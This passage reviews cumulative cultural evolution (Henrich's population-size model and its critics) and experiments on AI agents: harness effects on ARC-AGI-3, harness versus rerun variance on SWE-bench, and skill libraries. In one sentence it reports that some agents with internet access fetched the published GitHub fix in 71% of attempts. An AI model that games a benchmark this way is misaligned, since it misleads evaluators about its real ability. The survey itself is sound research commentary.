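*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* distinguishes between improving traits that exploit a given set of natural phenomena and expanding that set. It attributes the unusual diversity of human culture to the expansion. By analogy, rearranging the agent's existing tools would give it no new access to the world, but a live feed of the courier's tracking data would let it solve problems that no arrangement of those tools could.

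### Henrich's model of skill and population size

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that Tasmanians lost skills their ancestors had because isolation shrank the pool of people who could learn from each other. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago to 15 to 1 three thousand years later, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's sites, although one archaeologist thinks the early ones may have come from the guts of seals rather than from fishing.

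Henrich's model has N learners who each try to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is z_h. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person through luck or experiment. Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The copying loss, α, is the gap between z_h and the most common result, and β is the spread of the results.

The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner reaches

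z_h − α + 0.577β

Among N independent learners, the best one lies a further β ln N above that average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected skill of the best learner is therefore

z_h − α + β(0.577 + ln N)

This person now becomes the one whom the next generation copies. Because its members fall short by the same typical amount, the average rises or falls exactly as far as the top did. The expected change in average skill, per generation, is

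Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Henrich reaches this result through the Price equation, a general statement about any evolving quantity:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz)

f is the share of learners' attention that each person receives. The covariance is the gain from choosing a good teacher, which averages β ln N in this model. The remaining term, −α + 0.577β, is the change in skill caused by copying.

Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives a threshold of

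N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 12 points of skill and β is 2, then α/β = 6 and N* = e^5.423, or about 227 learners. A group of 100 would lose about 1.6 points per generation, and a group of 1,000 would gain about 3. The threshold is very sensitive to the quality of copying. At α/β = 7 the group needs 616 learners, and at α/β = 3 it needs only 12. A small population can therefore keep or improve its easy skills while it loses the hard ones. Henrich uses this to explain minor improvements in Tasmanian stone tools during the same period.

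The model covers one skill in one lineage. Mesoudi and Thornton note that it meets all their core criteria but none of the extended ones, so it can't describe a toolkit whose parts combine.

### The dispute over population size

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model's assumptions and its fit with the evidence. Its main theoretical objection is that people in small-scale societies don't all copy the best performer. Ethnographic studies suggest they learn mostly from their parents. When Vaesen and colleagues simulated learning from a same-sex parent, the link between population size and skill disappeared. In earlier simulations, the link also disappeared when learners copied the most common behaviour, and it held only over a certain range of population sizes when they copied at random.

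Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answer that the 2004 paper had already dealt with parents. Suppose learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and a parent otherwise. Then

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

With p = 0 nothing changes, as the critics' simulation found. With any p above 0, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that people start with what their parents teach them and update when they see someone more successful. Aka foragers, for instance, learn from great hunters. The reply seems right on this point, because the critics' argument requires that success play no part in whom people copy, and Vaesen and colleagues themselves cite a study in Fiji where it did.

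Critics of Henrich's model have a better case on complexity. The model is about skill, and Henrich connects it with complexity by calling a trait complex if it is hard to copy. Other researchers count a tool's parts or the dependencies between them, and when complexity is defined by dependencies, population size matters only under some conditions. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* suggests that having different definitions could be a strength, provided the models that use them agree. A loss of skill also doesn't have to lead to simpler technology. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group whose daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90. The group might switch to hand lines, but it might also practise more, trade more or make do with 90.

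Evidence is mixed on the hypothesis that larger populations develop more complex toolkits. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* cites a later count by Collard and co-workers in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food or other resources predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did.

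Henrich and colleagues reply that such tests count residents, whereas the theory concerns the effective population, meaning everyone who shares the relevant information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may therefore belong to a very large effective population. This is a fair reading of the model, but it also makes the theory hard to refute until somebody measures the contacts. Henrich and colleagues rely more on laboratory experiments, in which larger or better-connected groups kept and improved more skills. They leave Tasmania for a separate paper and maintain that their argument depends little on it. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), a summary from the home institution of one of the critics, reports that the Tasmanian record contradicts the demographic models. The experiments make the mechanism credible, but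 they can't establish that it caused any particular loss in prehistory.

### Copies of one model as learners

The threshold of 227 doesn't carry over directly to a folder of skills. In Henrich's model, each generation has to learn the skill by watching someone. An agent can copy a skill file exactly, and the old version remains on disk if the new one turns out worse, so almost nothing is lost in copying the text. Knowledge is still lost when someone has to put experience into words or apply another's words to a new case. The shop's agent may have learned by the end of a session that the payment tests are slow on Mondays, but leave that out of its note. Experiments with chains of agents measure how much of this knowledge is passed on.

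The number of learners is also harder to count. The ln N term in the formula comes from picking the best of N independent attempts. Copies of one frozen model share their weights, and if they also share instructions and notes, they will tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies that fall into 20 groups, and every copy in a group gets the same result. Picking the best of the 1,000 is then the same as picking the best of 20. With α = 12 and β = 2, a thousand independent learners would gain about 3 points per round, while these copies would lose almost 5. This is an inference from Henrich's formula and the distinction between census and effective population, not a measurement of AI systems, and the figure of 20 is invented.

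Copies of the same model can produce different results because random sampling varies their output and because they work with different tasks, tools and notes. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate human populations connected by migration, and in this model populations with different repertoires can produce extra innovations when they meet and combine them. Ten agents that keep separate skill libraries and occasionally exchange skills might therefore discover more than ten agents that share one library, though this would need to be tested.

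Henrich's learners also know whom to copy. A company can run tests to select the best skill automatically, which would make p close to 1, but the selection is only as good as the tests. If no test covers refunds, a thousand agents may all adopt a skill that handles refunds badly.

### The case for a social path

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI could gain from something like the social process behind cumulative culture. The argument starts from a limit on learning from a fixed body of data. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped bring about quantum physics, could not have predicted the result, so somebody had to produce new data.

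A program that learns by trial and error produces its own training data, but in a small and stable world it soon settles into repeating the same actions. Training a language model naively on its own output tends to remove the rare cases and leave less to learn from. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose other agents as a solution, because they keep changing the situation. A beginner at a board game learns nothing from a grandmaster who always wins, but two beginners who play each other always have an opponent of about the right strength, and each improvement by one gives the other a new problem to solve. The researchers call it compounding innovation when exploiting what one already knows keeps opening up new things to learn.

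They find that each social mechanism stalls on its own. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up cycling through a few strategies. Where invention takes a lot of effort, imitators do better than inventors and soon have little new to imitate. Programs that learn by imitation can acquire only behaviour that is already in their data. They argue that humans overcame these problems by combining competition, personal relationships and language with norms and institutions that direct rivalry towards useful ends. They acknowledge that the multi-agent systems of the time still failed to build new innovations on earlier ones.

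So the argument is partly a bet that mechanisms that were each partly successful will achieve more together. It also mostly concerns systems whose weights change as they learn, though agents with frozen models could still have an arms race through their files. If fraudsters' agents find a way around the shop's checks, the shop's agent writes a new check, the fraudsters adapt, and each side's library grows in response to the other's. The entries may not be new, however. In a short commentary on language models and human culture, Sahin asks whether such models will add significant modifications to the ratchet or mostly repeat existing knowledge.

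### Culture's products and taking part in culture

A sceptic can accept the social-path argument about humans and still deny that current AI systems are on such a path. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) does so by distinguishing the products of cultural transmission from the process. A model trained on centuries of court judgments has the products, but it has not decided disputes, written opinions that later judges cited or distinguished, or developed a doctrine through practice. In the common law, judges respond to earlier judgments and write new ones that later judges use, and even a good library of judgments can't do that by itself. Bakshi also cites Tomasello's explanation that humans transmit skills so faithfully because they can attend to a goal together and know that they are doing so.

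Bakshi treats institutions as a further constraint, since their rules, procedures and offices persist when the people in them change. In his view, current AI systems are tools inside institutions and do not help to change them. He concludes that a system which can't inherit, reinterpret and extend earlier knowledge lacks part of what makes human civilisation intelligent. But he concedes that it is harder to show that general intelligence requires taking part in transmission than that it requires the products of transmission. He defends the more moderate claim that the intelligence of a civilisation lies in its processes of transmission and not in single minds, which counts against trying to build general intelligence as one isolated system.

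His claim that no deployed system took part "in the relevant sense" as of early 2026 depends heavily on what taking part means. If it means that others build on one's contributions, the shop's agent already takes part in a small way, because every later programmer and session works from code that includes its rounding fix. If it means having the standing to dispute a rule and being answerable for the outcome, the agent does not take part, because the reviewer is responsible.

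Accumulation doesn't require the more demanding kind of participation. The shop could still become more capable each month if people did all the revising and the agent only used the results. The ratchet would then depend on the staff and would stop if they left. To find out how much the agent contributes, the shop could let only people revise the skills and standing instructions for a few months, then accept the agent's revisions too, and compare how often later work builds on the revisions from each period.

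## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness

If the shop compared two periods of several months, it would struggle to interpret the result, because over that time the tasks change, the programmers gain experience and the supplier may replace the model. Experiments avoid most of these problems by giving one frozen model the same tasks under two harnesses. In some experiments, changing the harness has tripled the model's score, while in others it has made no more difference than running the same setup twice.

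### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for additions as different as a web browser and a few worked examples in the instructions. The unit is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores p on some test, and p* once it has the addition. If developers would have needed compute C′ to reach p* by training alone, then

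compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A model with a search tool that matches an unaided model trained with five times the compute has a gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues compared scores from published papers rather than running their own experiments. Where a small model with an addition beat a larger one without it, they took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the addition's gain. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, which puts Toolformer's gain above 20. Most of the additions in the survey had a gain above 5, and some above 20. An agent called LATS had a gain above 10 on a programming test, though it cost about 80 times as much to run as the model with ordinary prompting.

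These multipliers can't describe current systems, because each was measured on a particular model family, model size and test. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. Asking a model to reason step by step tends to help large models more than small ones. Unaided models have also changed since 2023. Developers now train tool use and planning into the weights, so a new model may already have much of the capability that older additions supplied. A new estimate would need models of one design trained with different amounts of compute. It would matter for any rule that treats training compute as a measure of capability.

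The survey also includes methods that change the model's weights, such as Toolformer and training models to follow instructions. Only some of its multipliers, including those for worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, are for methods that keep the model fixed.

### Keeping a game's history in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence for AI systems. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, chooses an action such as moving or clicking, and then sees the new grid. It has to work out how the game works and what counts as winning without being told. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but ARC Prize holds back a semi-private set for its official scores.

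If people typically need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is (h/a)², capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6 and total 21, so an agent that never gets past the first level earns at most 1/21 of the credit, or about 5%. A harness that helps an agent carry its discoveries into later levels can therefore raise the score sharply, and 25 points here aren't equivalent to 25 points on a test that counts completed tasks.

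GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting, and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of early moves.

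OpenAI ran the same model through its own interface, which keeps the model's reasoning in the history and compacts the history when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate figures for the two settings, so we don't know how much each contributed to the gain. OpenAI also sells the model, so it has an interest in reporting a higher score.

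ARC Prize itself has since found an effect in the same direction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives a newer OpenAI model's scores on the semi-private games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long histories. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

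| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The harnesses differ by 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and by 80.5 points when both use low effort. Effort greatly affects the score in the Standard harness but hardly changes it in the other. Perhaps extra reasoning partly makes up for reasoning that the harness discarded, but that wouldn't explain why the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

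Careless note-taking probably didn't cause the gap. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as precise and dense, in a shorthand the model made up for each game to record positions, rules and planned moves. But even good notes leave out details that seemed unimportant at the time. Preserving the state also cost less, about $17,300 for the set against $26,100 at maximum effort, because the model had less to work out again.

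OpenAI's result can't be compared directly with this one, because the public games are easier by design. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagree about which harness is the right one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That is reasonable for ranking models, but someone who wants to know what a product can do needs the score with those settings, and ARC Prize now publishes both.

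A harness can also save the agent's full history. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the harness writes each observation, action and outcome to a log file, which the agent searches with text-search commands or its own programs. Saving only a summary makes later retrieval easy, but it may discard a detail that turns out to matter a hundred moves later. A full log keeps that detail, and a coding agent can still find it. In one game the agent wrote a simulator of the rules it had inferred, replayed every logged action through it, and revised a rule when the predicted grids didn't match the recorded ones.

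Their comparison is stricter than OpenAI's, because the agent without the log had the same tools and could write its own notes. Across three models on the public games, the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points. Adding tools for writing notes to the log improved scores little further. The log also compared well with far more elaborate designs. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with a rival harness that has about 600 lines of instructions for building a simulator of each game. With the log and about 30 lines of instructions, it scored 41.2% and used less than a fifth as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and the unit suppliers charge by).

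Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, achieved with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the model's official 30.16%. The official score, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from the semi-private games and a harness without tools. Strands Agents mentions 734 scripts across 25 games, the size of the public set, so the two scores almost certainly come from different games. The difference of about 70 points therefore doesn't measure the value of the harness, and the 99.95% is self-reported by Strands Agents.

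### Harness swaps compared with reruns

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that fixes a bug on one run may fail to fix it on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing the harness changes a score by more than rerunning the same model on the same tasks in the same harness.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three production harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two offer many tools and compact long histories. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and cannot shorten its history. The two main task sets came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems scored by automated tests. hard45 contains the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take more than an hour, and pool447 contains 447 of the remaining tasks, 445 of which Liu and Han could score. All seven models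 attempted hard45, four attempted pool447, and one also attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks. The agents had no internet access, because in early trials with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

On hard45, no harness led consistently, and the average differences between them were 1.5 points or less. The larger set, pool447, allows tighter bounds. The table gives the difference in success rate on that set in percentage points, with its 90% interval in brackets. A positive number means the harness named first had the higher success rate.

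| Model | Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code against OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent against OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

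In eight of the twelve cells, the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely. Averaged over the four models, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent lies within 2 points, though the difference for a single model could be larger.

On hard45, rerunning the same model and harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, from success to failure or the reverse. Changing the harness also typically changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out in the total, but GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code still solved 22 of the 45 tasks in one run and 19 in the next. If the shop tried a new harness on 45 old bug reports and solved three more than before, it would have learned almost nothing about which harness was better. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only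 about half the time, and that even 445 tasks can't reliably detect one below about 5 points.

A single run can mislead on the larger set too. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on pool447, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. With the same model, Claude Code came first in one run of the data-analysis tasks and last in the next, and on the spreadsheet tasks a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses was unlikely.

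Two larger differences survive this scrutiny, one against OpenCode and one in its favor. With Qwen3.8-27B on pool447, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode did not. This ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, up from 86, which fits this explanation but could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard45, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, solving 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On pool447, the same model's results under those two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

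Costs also depended on the pairing of model and harness. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on hard45, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, without solving detectably more tasks. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But mini-SWE-agent isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it took 141 steps, compared with Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens because each step resends the growing history.

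### Splitting the variation in scores

A harness can matter without being better on average, if it suits some models and hinders others. Statisticians call this an interaction. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, separate it from the other sources of variation by writing the score of model m in harness h on run s as

yₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

Here μ is the average of all scores, and αₘ is how far the model's own average lies from it. βₕ is the same for the harness. The interaction γₘₕ is whatever remains in a pair's average after adding those effects, and εₘₕₛ is the distance of one run from its pair's average. When every model runs in every harness equally often, the squares of these parts add up exactly to the total variation:

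SS_total = SS_model + SS_harness + SS_interaction + SS_rerun

SS stands for the sum of squares over all runs. Wang and colleagues define the harness share as (SS_harness + SS_interaction) / SS_total.

An invented example with no rerun noise shows how this works.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 55 |

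The overall average is 55. Model A averages 10 points below it and model B 10 points above, so SS_model is 4 × 10² = 400. Both harnesses average 55, so SS_harness is 0. Based on the model averages alone, model A should score 45 in either harness, but it scores 5 points less in one and 5 more in the other. Model B does the reverse, so SS_interaction is 4 × 5² = 100. The total is 500, and the harness share is 100/500, or 20%, all of it from interaction. A buyer who saw only the harness averages would conclude that the choice of harness doesn't matter, although it changes each model's score by 10 points.

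Suppose each pair runs twice, scoring 2 points above its average once and 2 points below it once. The model and interaction sums double to 800 and 200 because there are twice as many runs. The variation between reruns adds 8 × 2² = 32, about 3% of the total. With only one run per pair, we couldn't have separated this noise from the interaction, and a lucky score would have looked like a good fit between model and harness.

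Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for another 12% and differences between repeat runs for 18%. The harness share was highest, at 40%, for finding facts in long patient histories. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeat runs accounted for 40%, more than the model did. Harnesses differed mostly in whether the agent delivered an answer at all. In eight of ten comparisons limited to questions that every harness had answered, average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

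In May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. To test this, they ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, and report these average success rates.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
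|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Splitting the nine averages as in the invented example gives about 88% for the harness, 9% for the interaction and 3% for the model. These percentages depend heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked models close together on a public ranking, which keeps the model's share small, and they built the minimal harness without retries, error recovery or history compression, which makes the harness's share large. They acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal. The design suits their narrower claim that a ranking of closely matched models means little if each ran in a different, undisclosed harness.

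*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It covers seven harnesses, ten models and 274 general office and programming tasks, plus 26 tasks that involve images or other media. Agents earn partial credit for each part of a task they complete, but get nothing if they break a safety rule. On the general tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't tell how much of the smaller gaps comes from random variation between runs.

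They did, however, check whether harness preferences carry over to new tasks. They chose the best harness for each model on one group of tasks, then tested it on another. Compared with using one shared harness for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by 2.5 to 2.7 points. So most of the apparent gain in average scores from matching harnesses to models didn't carry over to new tasks, though matching seems to help agents finish the last part of a task.

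### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that histories outgrow the context window. Wang and colleagues built a small harness in which they could switch off one function at a time, and limited each request to 65,536 tokens so that long histories would overflow. Without summaries, 67 of 72 browser sessions with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B overflowed, and its average score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. The score barely changed on clinical calculations, which use far fewer tokens. At the models' normal window sizes, the harness summarised the history in only 2 to 5% of sessions, which helps explain why ordinary comparisons between harnesses show such small differences. Lewis's large gain on programming tasks also came with a small context window.

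Overflow doesn't always lower the score. In one of Liu and Han's runs, 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent overflowed, but most were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses. Whether the agent can recover the lost information may matter more. A coding agent that forgets an edit can find it by opening the file, because the repository keeps the state of the work, but an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can't look at an earlier grid unless the harness has stored it. Fox and colleagues found the clearest gains from their log in games where the current grid doesn't reveal the rules, and their agents did steadily better with more powerful tools for searching the log. Both results support this idea, but Fox and colleagues tested only games, so whether the idea also explains the small differences between harnesses in software repair is still a conjecture.

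Comparing a deficient harness with a mature one also inflates the difference. In the grid from Zhang and colleagues, moving from the minimal to the full harness added 10 points on average, while moving from the improved to the full one added about 5. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a bare connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. In *Harness-Bench*, the harnesses Goose and Nanobot have the lowest overall averages, and leaving them out reduces the gap between best and worst to under 5 points for seven of the ten models. This calculation alone proves little, because dropping the worst performers shrinks any gap, but there is also direct evidence of a fault in Nanobot. In 38 of 237 DeepSeek sessions that Yao and colleagues inspected, it had replaced a tool's output with a notice about compaction before the output reached the model.

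A simple harness can work well. mini-SWE-agent has one tool and was competitive with two full products, and Fox and colleagues got most of their gain from a plain text file. Adding functions can lower performance. Hermes, one harness in the medical study, hides tools behind a search function to save space. Turning this feature off raised one model's score on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50.

Liu and Han's reruns show that differences of a few points on a few dozen tasks may be noise, so many of the single-run results in *Harness-Bench* are uncertain. But noise can't plausibly explain the largest differences. Astra did far better at all six effort levels when its reasoning was preserved, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 39 points lower in one harness than in another.

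Training for a particular harness may explain some of the rest. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained further on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. That supports the explanation for models with such extra training, but the evidence for commercial models is mixed. OpenAI says its models learn to rely on seeing their earlier reasoning, which the official ARC-AGI-3 harness removed. But Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on hard45 in Anthropic's own harness than in the other two, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 tasks in its maker's harness, within the range of its results in the other three.

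Qwen3.8-27B's failure in Goose seems to come from a pattern of tool use learned elsewhere. In 261 sessions, the model made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, nearly all of them to a file-reading tool that OpenCode provides and Goose doesn't. Other models read the files through Goose's command line. Yao and colleagues show the mismatch but not its origin. To establish that training caused it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on records from different harnesses, then test each model in the other harnesses. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards developing models and harnesses together, which would make such mismatches more common.

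More than one of these explanations can apply at once. The largest gains come from long games in which the harness discarded information the model needed and had learned to use. The smallest come from software repairs in mature products, where the files preserve the work and the harnesses differ mainly in convenience. In cases between these two, a published harness gain is hard to interpret without a rerun, the name of the model and a description of the weaker harness.

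### What a change of harness leaves unmeasured

Like Lewis's comparison, these experiments measure how much an addition helps at one moment, because each task starts from scratch. A 20-point gain from a log therefore doesn't show whether the agent would gain another 20 points after a year of keeping logs. A harness that produces no gain on the first day might also still allow a skill library to grow.

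Something like accumulation can occur within a single game. When ARC Prize gave Astra the full log and a place to run code, the model wrote a program to find routes through a maze, then one for combat rules, then one to predict how patrols would move. We can't tell from the final score how much the later programs depended on the earlier ones.

Fox and colleagues had an agent play five games in a row of NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. With the log of earlier games still available, the agent scored up to 2.2 times as much as an agent without the log, which shows that the benefit lasted beyond a single game. But every game began from the same random starting point, so the agent could benefit just from remembering where the dangers were, without turning what it had learned into anything that a later game could improve.

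## Experiments on memory and skill libraries

A log of where the dangers are helps an agent that returns to the same dungeon. In a different dungeon, the agent needs more general knowledge, such as how to explore a dark room safely, and developers build skill libraries to store such procedures. Good procedures written by people raise agents' scores substantially. Agents have had much less success with procedures they write themselves, unless something outside the model shows them which ones are wrong.

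### From an attempt to a skill

Work on skill libraries usually starts from Voyager (2023), an agent that played the building game Minecraft. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Voyager set itself tasks, wrote a program for each one, corrected the program when the game returned errors, and added it to a library. Each skill was a single fixed function that could call earlier ones. For example, a program for making a stone tool could call one for collecting wood.

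Liu and colleagues' SimSkill applies a similar loop to SUMO, a program that simulates road traffic. For its 147th skill, for example, the agent noticed that its library covered traffic lights that follow a fixed plan or react to waiting cars, but not lights that anticipate arrivals. It set itself the task of building such a controller, retrieved its skills for forecasting, placing detectors and timing signals, combined them, and ran the result in the simulator.

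A critic, which is the same model with different instructions and a fresh context, then rejected the work. The agent had tested the controller with only one setting, a minimum green phase of 8 seconds, which had forced most of the controller's decisions. The agent revised the experiment, and the critic accepted the second attempt. In another step, the system checked whether the episode had produced anything new and reusable. It created a skill with three scripts and a page of knowledge about when prediction helps, although the experiment had not shown that predictive control was better.

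The agent stored the skill under a short description. For each later task, the harness compares this description with the task when it picks at most ten skills and pages to offer the agent. The episode also changed two older skills. One of them now includes an instruction to try important settings at several plausible values before comparing controllers. Finally, a maintenance pass checked the changed scripts and the links between entries.

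Unlike Voyager, SimSkill keeps skills that combine written instructions, which a model can adapt to a new case, with scripts that run the same way every time. It also learns from failure. In one episode the agent assumed that the simulator SUMO couldn't simulate a bicycle-sharing scheme, and the critic refuted three successive versions of this claim. The agent wrote no skill, but it recorded what the simulator can do and corrected two existing pages. It also concluded that the simulator may be able to do things its memory doesn't mention. It kept that lesson only until the session ended, because SimSkill can't revise the instructions that govern its learning.

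### Skills that people write

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help when people write and check them. The current version has 87 tasks from specialised fields such as finance and hydrology, and a program checks each result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of 15 models and four harnesses on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

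In one task, the agent had to find the river stations at risk of flooding. Agents without skills tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that American government hydrologists use and gave the function calls for fitting it. Agents with the skill succeeded 68.5% of the time.

The average gain was measured using high-quality skills on tasks chosen to need them. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, and they took their skills from the top quarter by quality. The chosen skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general circulation. Some of the most effective skills also state the exact file format that the checking program requires, which may matter less in a job without such a program. Li and colleagues also note that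 they didn't give agents irrelevant text of the same length as a control, so the experiment can't separate the value of the procedure from the effect of a longer prompt.

Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, so chance could explain any single case. Judging by the run records, some sound skills may have done harm by leading agents to use an elaborate optimisation method when a simple one would have worked, and others by replacing a better approach that the model would have chosen by itself.

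An earlier version, from February 2026, found nearly the same average gain, 16.2 points, with seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks. Performance fell on sixteen of those tasks. The tasks, models and harnesses all changed between the versions, so the similar averages don't show that the benefit has stayed constant.

### Skills that agents write before they try the task

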